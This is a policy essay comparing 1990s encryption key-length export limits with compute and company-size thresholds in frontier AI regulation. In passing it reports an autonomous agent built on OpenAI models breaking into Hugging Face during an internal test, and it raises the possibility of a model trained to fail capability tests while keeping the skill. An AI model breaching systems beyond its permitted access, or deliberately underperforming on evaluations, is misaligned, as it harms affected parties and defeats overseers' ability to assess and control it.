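# Frontier AI Thresholds and the Overbreadth of Encryption Export Controls

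## The encryption limits of the 1990s and the question they raise for AI

For most of the 1990s, the United States restricted the export of encryption software based on a single number, the length of the key. Officials wanted to keep strong encryption away from the foreign governments and other parties whose messages American intelligence read. The limit also weakened the encryption in web browsers and office programs that people used for online shopping and ordinary work, and in January 2000 the government largely dropped it.

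Some laws and proposals for regulating artificial intelligence single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. Others use the size of the company or a model's results on tests of dangerous skills. Most aim to exempt the great majority of models. Supporters think such thresholds can cover a handful of dangerous systems with little burden on anyone else. Critics think they repeat the mistake of the key-length limit on encryption. Which side is right depends on what went wrong with the encryption limit and whether AI thresholds have the same fault.

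### Terms

A rule is over-inclusive, or overbroad, when it restricts many things that do not pose the danger it addresses. It is under-inclusive when it fails to restrict some of the things that do. A city's ban on dogs over 30 kilograms would be both, because it would prohibit placid Newfoundlands and allow vicious terriers. It would have both faults because it uses weight as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the danger itself. Regulators use proxies because they can seldom measure a danger directly before the harm happens.

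An export control requires a government licence before an item or technology goes abroad or to a foreign person, so it can apply even within the country. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), part of a study that Congress had requested, describes how officials applied the American rules to open scientific meetings inside the United States, reasoning that foreigners in the audience might carry the information home.

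A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. For a model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens, this gives about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the two compute thresholds that appear most often in current laws.

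### How a key-length limit works

Encryption scrambles a message using a key, a string of ones and zeros. In the simplest systems, the same key unscrambles it. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key, and if the cipher is well designed, no faster method exists. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the search. A computer that tries r keys per second needs at most 2^n / r seconds to find the right one, and half that on average.

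A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 2^56, about 72 quadrillion. The 16 extra bits multiply the work of trying every possible key by 2^16, or 65,536.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group in San Francisco, used a machine it had built for less than $250,000 to attack the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. The machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a contest message in 56 hours, after testing about a quarter of the possible keys. Rambus' *DES Key Search*, an account of the machine's design, gives a slightly higher speed of more than 92 billion keys a second when the machine found the key. The times in the table are the number of keys divided by the lower speed.

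| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all of them | Place in the export debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12.5 seconds | Limit for easy export from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days | Limit from the end of 1996, at first with conditions |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.6 years | International figure of 1998 for mass-market products |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years | What customers had come to expect by 1998 |

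A fixed key length gives less protection every year, because computers get faster. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the same National Research Council study, recounts two early attacks on 40-bit keys. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, recovered the key to a dummy order form from Netscape's online shop in 8 days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in 8 days on one $83,000 graphics computer, which could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. EFF's machine, two and a half years later, cost about three times as much and tested keys about a hundred thousand times faster. The comparison is loose, because EFF's chips could only test DES keys and the earlier attacks were on another cipher, but no reasonable allowance for these differences would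 make 40-bit keys secure.

Key length was an imperfect measure even of the work needed to break a message. Some ciphers take longer to set up for each trial key, which slows an attacker down. The programmer Michael Paul Johnson (1997) told a cryptography mailing list how he had got his encryption program, Quicrypt, through export review. The authorities insisted on a limit of 32 bits for each message's random key. Johnson worked out several reasons why a 32-bit key in his program took roughly as much work to break as a 40-bit key in the approved ciphers, including a slower set-up and the need to crack every message separately. If he was right, the officials had a certain amount of work in mind, and 40 bits was the key length that matched it for two particular ciphers.

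### The limits from 1992 to 2000

After the Second World War, when governments were almost the only users of encryption, the United States classed all of it as a munition. The State Department kept the Munitions List and took advice on codes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Until 1983 every export of encryption needed its own licence. The Commerce Department had milder rules for civilian goods with some military use. State could refuse a licence on very general grounds and take as long as it needed, and no court could review the decision. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and needed specific grounds to refuse, and the law required it to consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent elsewhere. Once a product had moved to the Commerce list, the government reviewed it only once. Software companies therefore fought mainly over which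 list their products belonged on, and the key-length limit began as a way to move products from State's list to Commerce's.

An agreement of 17 July 1992 loosened the export limits on encryption software. Reason's *Code Words* reported that the NSA reached it with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, after Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to lift the limits on all commercially available encryption programs. Companies could now export programs with 40-bit keys if they used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security. Other ciphers still needed individual permission, and the State Department still barred DES from exported mass-market software, according to the journalist Simson Garfinkel in *NSA allows encryption*. Critics told Garfinkel that 40 bits would promote "a false sense of security". Avadis Tevanian of the computer maker NeXT estimated that a few hundred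 of his company's workstations could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in a day.

The detailed conditions appeared in a State Department newsletter that October. Digital Data Security Limited, a New Zealand seller of encryption software and a fierce critic of the controls, later reprinted them. Besides the 40-bit limit, the conditions set a 512-bit limit on the public-key system that two computers use to agree on a key. (Public-key systems rest on different mathematics and need much longer keys for the same strength.) The National Research Council adds that users must not be able to alter the encryption, and that the State Department tested each product by sending the vendor test data and a random key. If the vendor's program encrypted the data and the result matched, the product qualified automatically. When the Council reported in 1996, the conditions had still not appeared in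 the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, so the department could change them without asking for public comment. They entered the published regulations only at the end of that year.

Officials then looked for a way to permit longer keys without losing access to messages. They chose key escrow, later renamed key recovery, in which a third party holds a copy of the key and the authorities can obtain it. In 1993 the government proposed an 80-bit escrow standard, known for its Clipper chip, but few adopted it. In August 1995 the government offered to ease export controls on software with 64-bit keys if the keys were held in escrow.

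The next actual change came at the end of 1996. On 15 November, President Clinton ordered control of most encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* records. Two rules carried out the move on 30 December. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed the items from the Munitions List, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) placed them under Commerce's control. The transfer came with a bargain, described in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), a history by an inventor of public-key cryptography and a scholar of encryption policy. In 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit DES products quite freely if they signed an undertaking to develop key recovery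 in the meantime.

The bargain ended before its two years were up. In September 1998, two months after EFF had broken a 56-bit message in public, the government relaxed the rules for products with keys up to 56 bits and dropped the promise. In January 1999, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*, EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers together broke another 56-bit message in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Diffie and Landau call the 56-bit concession "too little, too late", since users around the world had by then settled on 128 bits. Also in 1998, American negotiators persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to agree on a common limit. Mass-market encryption with keys up to 64 bits would be exempt from controls, and by implication stronger products would not be. However, each member kept discretion over its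 own controls, and several had never restricted encryption exports at all.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January 2000, ended the central role of key length in export controls and tied the rules much more closely to who bought a product and how it would be used. Diffie and Landau explain that exporters of widely sold "retail" products had to submit them for one review and could ship after thirty days unless the government objected. For other products, the customer's identity mattered most, and selling to foreign governments remained harder than selling to foreign firms. Products meant to protect large communications networks did not count as retail, however widely they sold, because American interception mainly targeted national communications systems.

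Several pressures led to the retreat, and participants weigh them differently. Peter Trei (2014), in *On 40-bit encryption*, recalls that a volunteer effort he joined in 1995 broke a 40-bit key in three weeks with about 300 personal computers, which led foreign buyers to ridicule the export products. He remembers the 56-bit concession following within months, but the rule came more than a year later. Diffie and Landau put more weight on the growth of the Internet and of open-source software, which has no single manufacturer for a licensing office to deal with. They also cite a bill to free encryption exports, which had passed five congressional committees by 1999, and a lawsuit by the Berkeley graduate student Daniel Bernstein, who had persuaded two courts that the controls on source code violated free speech.

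### What the limit caught

Reason reported that before the 1992 agreement, the NSA had used the munitions rules to stop exports of antivirus software and other commonly available programs. The agreement allowed companies to export a good deal of software, but only in weakened form, and much of that weakened software was also used in the United States.

American law placed no limit on encryption sold inside the United States. But American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and a second version of a product costs money to market and support for as long as anyone uses it. Few customers bought software for its encryption. Many vendors therefore built one version that would pass export review and sold it to everyone.

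The National Research Council concluded that export controls had reduced the strength of encryption in many products sold in the United States. Netscape's browser, for example, came in two versions. The boxed version sold in American shops used 128-bit keys by default when it connected to an American server. The version on the Internet, which foreigners could download, was limited to the exportable strength. Downloading was so much easier that far more Americans had the weaker version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which American customers could replace, but the Council expected many of them not to. The Federal Bureau of Investigation, which did not favor strong encryption, also told the Council that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products in the country.

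The State Department and the NSA asserted control even over programs that did no encryption themselves but let users add their own, although the regulations did not mention such programs. One large vendor told the Council that it hesitated to build modular software at all, because it feared that an interface between modules would fail review. Business travellers needed a temporary export licence to take an encrypting laptop abroad, and faced criminal penalties without one. In February 1994 the government promised to end that requirement, but it took two years to do so.

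The limit also continued to weaken security after its repeal. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the server first agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s programmers had added "export-grade" methods so that American and foreign products could communicate, and many servers kept accepting them afterwards. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker between a browser and a server could tamper with the opening exchange to make them use a 512-bit RSA key, the export size of 1992. By then, the attacker could break such a key within hours on rented computers. A second attack, Logjam, followed in May 2015 and forced connections down to 512-bit keys in Diffie–Hellman, another common method of key exchange. Fifteen years after the January 2000 rule, if someone's software still supported the old methods, any capable attacker could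 exploit the weakness that officials had wanted in the messages of foreign targets.

### Costs and foreign substitutes

No one produced a convincing estimate of what the encryption limits cost. The National Research Council's low and high estimates of the affected market differed by a factor of more than 100. The low estimate was a few hundred million dollars a year, roughly the sales of products that only provided security. The high estimate was many tens of billions, the value of all hardware and software that might include encryption.

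Industry groups offered their own estimates, which are hard to reconcile. One trade survey counted $160 million in known losses for 1993. The same year, the Business Software Alliance estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. Losses are hard to measure, largely because lost sales leave little evidence. A foreign buyer who expects licensing trouble may never approach an American firm. A buyer who wants a spreadsheet with good encryption buys the whole program elsewhere, so it is unclear whether to count the price of the program or only that of the encryption feature. National security officials thought the industry's figures were considerably overstated. The Council accepted the low figure as a minimum and expected it to grow, which seems about as much as the evidence supports.

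Critics also argued that the limit was under-inclusive, because foreigners could get strong encryption without American help. Trusted Information Systems had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Digital Data Security Limited attributes to the Economic Strategy Institute a September 1997 count of 1,601 products from 941 firms in 30 countries, including 653 from 472 firms outside the United States. These counts make the foreign substitutes look better than they were. The Council examined brochures for some of the foreign products and found serious faults in how they handled keys. According to its manual, one British product accepted a key of a single character. The Council added that American products were not necessarily better. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 had found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign maker,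 so foreign customers who could buy a separate encryption program could not easily buy a foreign word processor or browser with encryption built in.

For that reason the Council thought that the controls had worked to some extent. They had slowed the everyday use of encryption around the world, because convenient products came from American companies and separate security programs were a nuisance to use. But they could not stop a determined adversary. Major powers designed their own ciphers, some of which the United States could not break for any practical purpose. An American company could sell a product without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which then added encryption and resold the product. The government allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which had working encryption code printed in it, but refused permission for a disk with the same code. There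 was some logic to this, since typing in the code takes time and introduces errors, and any obstacle is better than none. But the people with the most to hide were also the most willing to put up with a nuisance, so the limit most affected people who used whatever protection came with their software.

### Exemptions by use, and the appeal of a number

Officials knew that some civilians needed strong encryption, and they exempted several uses. Products meant only for banking or money transactions could have keys of any length. Officials recognised that the world's financial system deserved good protection, and banks had been the main buyers of encryption when the exemption became law. Products that only checked a user's identity, controlled access or detected tampering with data went to the Commerce list automatically. Outside the written exemptions, officials usually granted licences to American-controlled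 companies abroad, and to banks and insurers for their internal messages.

These distinctions were hard to maintain in practice. A program that checks identities often uses the same cipher as one that hides messages. Kerberos, a widely used system for verifying who is logging in to a computer, had a small secondary function that could encrypt a connection. To avoid falling under the rules, most sites that offered Kerberos removed all its encryption code, including the parts that the identity checks relied on. The banking exemption became hard to apply once shops and their customers started paying one another over the Internet, because financial messages no longer travelled only between banks. One vendor got permission to export strong encryption for online commerce, on condition that it covered only a small part of each message.

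So the list of exemptions grew. The notice *BXA Crypto Export Rule* (1998) quotes the summary of a September 1998 rule that eased exports of general-purpose encryption of any key length to banks and financial institutions in specified countries. A rule of 31 December 1998, which the Commerce Department's export bureau, now BIS, still lists, covered exports to American subsidiaries, insurance companies, medical users and online merchants, with some provision for foreign commercial firms. The exemptions seem to show officials gradually identifying who had a legitimate need for encryption above the limit, and by the end of 1998 it was becoming hard to name a kind of business without that need.

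The Council looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and could not find one. It thought the number was most likely a political compromise among everyone involved. There was still a reasonable case for having some number, which the Council sets out in a footnote on two ways of regulating. A rule that depends on an official's judgement can take account of circumstances, but it works only if companies trust the official, and in encryption licensing they did not. Almost every company that testified complained that decisions were unpredictable, and some reasons for refusal were classified, so applicants could not learn them. One firm had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software with its own foreign offices, a request that its government contacts had called a formality. A clear numerical limit avoids these problems, but the Council notes that companies go right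 up to the limit and design around it.

Diffie and Landau compare key length to the calibre of a gun. Small arms have civilian uses and artillery does not, so a rule based on calibre separates hunters from armies fairly well. Officials hoped key length would separate civilian from military encryption in the same way, but a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar transfer between banks is indistinguishable from one good enough to protect a top-secret message. Setting the limit at 56 or 64 bits instead of 40 would have changed which systems were restricted without separating the two uses any better.

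### Two kinds of line

Like a speed limit, a key-length limit and a compute threshold each restrict everything above a set value of a measurable quantity. A rule of this form may or may not be overbroad, depending on who has good reason to exceed that value and what the rule requires of them when they do.

Practically everyone had good reason to use encryption stronger than the limit. An online shop, for example, needs keys too long for thieves to search with computers that anyone can rent. Diffie and Landau also observe that very strong systems seemed no more expensive to build or run than weak ones, and buyers asked why they should accept less. Little except the rule and its side effects kept ordinary users below the limit, and as computers improved, the products below it became useless for protecting data.

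Critics of the encryption limit tend to overlook that, for signals intelligence, ordinary users were arguably part of the target. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. When few messages are encrypted, encryption itself marks a message as interesting. When most are encrypted, even weakly, the equipment can no longer filter them, and its disks fill up. The National Research Council makes a similar point about PGP, a free e-mail encryption program whose author, Philip Zimmermann, was under criminal investigation for three years. In its view, two copies abroad threatened nobody, but 20 million might. If the danger was the spread of encryption, a popular browser was exactly what the rule was meant to restrict, and critics can call the rule overbroad only if they judge that the public's need for security mattered more than the loss of intelligence.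 The Council made that judgement in 1996, when it found that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It seems to have been right, but somebody who gave more weight to intelligence could have considered the limit well aimed.

A threshold on training compute differs from the encryption limits because few organisations cross it. Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP takes very large amounts of money and specialised hardware, and a company that wants a model for an ordinary purpose can usually adapt or rent an existing one. A rule that only requires developers above the threshold to test their models and report the results therefore affects few parties directly. But these models may have millions of users, and a rule that restricts who may use them affects all of those people at once. The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which required a licence for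 foreign access to two Anthropic models, was a rule of this second kind. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers will cross any fixed threshold, much as computers became able to break encryption with a fixed key length.

The encryption limit was overbroad because ordinary users needed stronger encryption than it allowed. A browser maker, for example, needed keys longer than 40 bits to sell a browser that could protect a credit card number. Whether a compute threshold is overbroad likewise depends on who needs to exceed it. It is much less obvious that a hospital or a small software firm needs to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It is harder to say whether they need to use such a model, and the answer could change within a few years if ordinary work comes to depend on them.

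## The case for thresholds on training compute and company size

The case for compute thresholds starts from the fact that few organisations need to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) make this case at the greatest length in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter to single out a small group of general-purpose models for a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine each developer's obligations. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk, but they think it is acceptable if crossing the threshold places a fairly small burden on a developer and the regulator can relax the requirements later.

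### Why supporters choose compute

The main attraction of these thresholds is that a government and a company can tell whether the rules apply before training starts. Both need to know this early because the government may want the company to guard a model's weights against theft during training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 listed authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argues that any legal definition should make this possible. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but developers have a good estimate of the total computing it will need, because computing is so expensive that they plan it carefully.

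Large amounts of computing are also hard to hide. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 AI chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would occupy about 41,000 chips for three months, and real training runs would need more because they fall short of full speed. A cloud company that owns the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Checking a claim about a model's abilities requires much more access. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that regulators can track chips and electricity to see which companies are scaling up, and can roughly predict how capable the next model will be.

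A developer who avoids a compute threshold by using less compute also gets a weaker model, if the training method stays the same, and the regulator was willing to exempt weaker models anyway. If the rule used a test score instead, the developer might train the model to fail the test while keeping the skill. Better methods produce the same abilities with less compute over time, and Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That seems fair to the developers, but the threshold still exempts a more capable model, whether the cause is progress or evasion.

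Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million. These estimates are low because they assume cheap chip rental and leave out staff and earlier experiments. A year earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had put the cost of a 10^26 run at nearly $100 million or more. On either figure, a university laboratory or a new company is unlikely to cross 10^26, and a firm that does can probably pay for some testing and paperwork. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also counts the automatic exemption for smaller developers as an advantage because it protects competition.

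Training compute is only an indirect measure of danger. More compute reduces a model's loss, which for a language model is its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk, but Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is imperfect. They argue that the alternatives are worse filters, because direct estimates of risk are immature and laborious, and nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have. Anderljung and colleagues expect any definition to be over-inclusive at first, since nobody can yet tell in advance which models will be dangerous. They therefore want a clear exemption for everything below a figure such as 10^26 FLOP, so that small and academic developers don't have to wonder whether the law covers them.

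### Working out which side of the line a model falls

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × weights × tokens, where the six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The computer multiplies by the weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more.

A mid-sized model might have 70 billion weights and train on 15 trillion tokens:

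6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63 percent of the European threshold of 10^25 and about 6 percent of the usual American one of 10^26. A very large model might have 2 trillion weights and train on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^12) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Training the very large model would take 48 times as much compute as the European threshold and nearly five times as much as the American one. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that compute would cost about $340 million, compared with about $4.4 million for the mid-sized model.

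Different choices by the developers could reverse both results. If the developer of the mid-sized model doubled the training text to 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP and the European rule would apply. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called a mixture of experts, and the formula counts only the weights in use. If the very large model used 100 billion of its 2 trillion weights at a time, it would need 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and fall below the American threshold.

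Lawmakers also have to decide which computing counts. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Later adjustment, or fine-tuning, usually added about 1 percent when they wrote, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Other firms often fine-tune a model many times over, so counting fine-tuning would bring many more companies under the rules. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, include fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report outside estimates that work after the main run had reached 10 to 20 percent of the total. They also ask whether a developer that has to repeat a failed stretch of training should count it twice. An error of 20 percent doesn't change whether most models cross a threshold, but a company just below one has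 a strong incentive to choose the method that keeps it there.

### What crossing the line should trigger

Heim and Koessler argue that the burden a regulator imposes should depend on the quality of the measure that triggers it. A compute threshold can justify requiring developers to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. Expensive safeguards should generally wait for evidence about the particular model. Some precautions, such as tight security for the weights, can come earlier, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. American environmental regulators similarly check the concentration of a contaminant before deciding whether to study a site in depth. Heim and Koessler would accept direct obligations for thresholds so high that only a handful of rich companies cross them.

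Other supporters would go further. Anderljung and colleagues consider requiring licences to release frontier models and possibly to develop them, though they warn that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes allowing only developers who accept oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems. The government could limit access to the newest chips to those developers. The compute threshold would rise over time to keep the number of covered systems small.

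These proposals are closer to the encryption controls than Heim and Koessler's is. The 40-bit limit was also formally a filter, because the State Department could approve a stronger product after individual review. But the exporter could not ship the product during the review, and the department had no deadline. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes the threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission and does not need approval before selling it. A filter is much less likely to repeat the mistake of the encryption controls if the developer can keep selling the product during the review.

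### The rules and bills at the end of 2026

The figure of 10^26 became standard in American proposals after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it for reporting duties in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states and Congress kept the number. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler doubt that a separate threshold makes sense for specialised biological tools, which depend more on data quality and need so little compute that many laboratories could cross it.

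| Rule | Line | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; the developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | In force; these duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $500 million of yearly revenue | Reports on new models and safety incidents; larger developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
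| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP and $500 million of yearly revenue for the main duties | Published safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, in a statute closely related to California's and New York's | State duties on frontier safety | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 FLOP; further duties at $1 billion and $10 billion of AI spending, with revenue tests | Reports for all; audits and outside verification for larger developers | Introduced in July 2026; in committee |
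| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | More than $100 million of training compute and at least $500 million of revenue from the system | The operator must be able to shut the system down; the government can order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in July 2026; in committee |

The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its training data and number of users. The compute figure is therefore less decisive than a key-length limit, and companies are less certain which rules apply to them.

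ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation, reports that three states have laws on frontier safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would replace part of this state regulation with a national system. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte says the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models".

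The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. The lowest covers any developer above 10^26 FLOP, which would have to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. The middle tier begins at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, with revenue above $50 million. These companies would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The top tier begins at $10 billion of spending, with revenue above $5 billion, and adds continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

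The Commerce Department could suspend a model above the thresholds only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the department made a fresh finding. The developer could get a hearing, at which the department would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Encryption exporters had no such protection at the State Department.

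The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small developers from an official who wants wider powers, but if better methods produced dangerous models below 10^26 FLOP, the department would need Congress to lower the compute threshold. The EU gives the Commission more freedom to amend its figure. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

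The bill also adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in later modifications, including fine-tuning. On one reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's open model, trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, would itself become a frontier developer. Its duties would be modest, but Heim and Koessler warned about this expansion, which would cover firms whose own computing never came near the threshold.

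Neither federal bill had left committee by late November. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that by late November Trahan had circulated a revised summary that would let stricter state laws stand.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest AI counterpart to the key-length limit was the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2025 but never enforced. Most of the rule dealt with chips. It exempted American allies from limits on the number of chips they could buy and denied chips to countries under an arms embargo (The Regulatory Review, *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls*, 2025). The rule also required a licence to export the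 weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. Companies from a list of close allies were exempt from this requirement.

Like the 40-bit limit, the compute threshold was a single technical number that decided whether software could be exported freely. But the rule didn't cover open weights, which a developer has published for anyone to download. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the effective limit would have risen as open models improved. Encryption companies had argued for much the same principle, saying that controls were pointless if foreigners could get an equivalent elsewhere. Because published weights were exempt, a developer who needed a licence to send weights to one foreign customer could publish them to the whole world without one. In the 1990s the government had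 similarly allowed the export of a book of encryption code but refused permission to export the same code on disk.

The rule would also have affected far fewer people than the encryption limit did. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau had long not counted it as an export when a company let foreigners use software on an American server without downloading it. On that view, requiring a licence to export a model's weights leaves foreign businesses free to use the model over the Internet. Foreign customers of 1990s software companies had no comparable option, because they ran the programs on their own computers.

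We don't know how the licence for weights would have worked in practice. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and states that it "has never been enforced". The new rule focuses on computing power and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that will rent large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. It exempts recommender systems for online shops and social media, so the bureau has again begun to write exceptions for ordinary commercial uses.

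### Why lawmakers added tests of revenue and spending

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, originally used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone. Critics objected that the bill would cover more and more ordinary developers as computing became cheaper, so the legislature added a second condition, that the computing for a model must have cost at least $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so in 2024 the two conditions covered nearly the same models. Because a fixed sum buys more computing every year, the second condition would have exempted larger and larger models over time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

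Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made the critics' point more generally in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that a threshold that covers only the frontier today will in time reach smaller firms that may be unable to comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by Newsom, advises lawmakers to choose a measure that suits their purpose. To protect start-ups, they can use revenue or the number of employees. To prevent misuse of a dangerous skill, they should use models' performance on tests of that skill. By this reasoning, a revenue test addresses over-inclusion but does little to identify dangerous models.

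The AI Kill Switch Act shows the problem with making coverage depend on sales. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would cover only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so the bill would probably not have covered the system that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of this problem. Its higher tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

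### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would make the company the main target of regulation. Their sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They say the law could instead use a different amount, or count only spending on computing. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

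Their main argument is that some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A powerful model without dangerous biological knowledge might work with a weaker model that has it. A rule that covers the security of the whole company can address dangers that a rule about models can miss. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because what the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory seldom makes it more dangerous.

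Regulating companies also has practical advantages over regulating models. A law that requires a report on each "new model" has to define that term, even though developers constantly adjust and combine their models. A company-based law can require regular reports on any major new ability the company finds in its systems, whatever it calls them. The list of frontier companies also changes more slowly than the list of frontier models, so lawmakers would have to revise the threshold less often.

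A company might try to avoid a threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators have long experience with such tricks, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by adding up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies.

The objection that a small firm can build a dangerous model is harder to answer. Some advocates of these thresholds raise the possibility that models well behind the frontier could one day help many people make biological weapons. A spending threshold would miss the small firms that built such models, and a compute threshold would miss them too if training took less than 10^26 FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues also worry that someone could take an open model from below the compute threshold and train it further until it exceeds the threshold.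 They suggest light requirements for releasing the weights of models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold, which would apply to some of the smaller developers that the threshold was meant to exempt.

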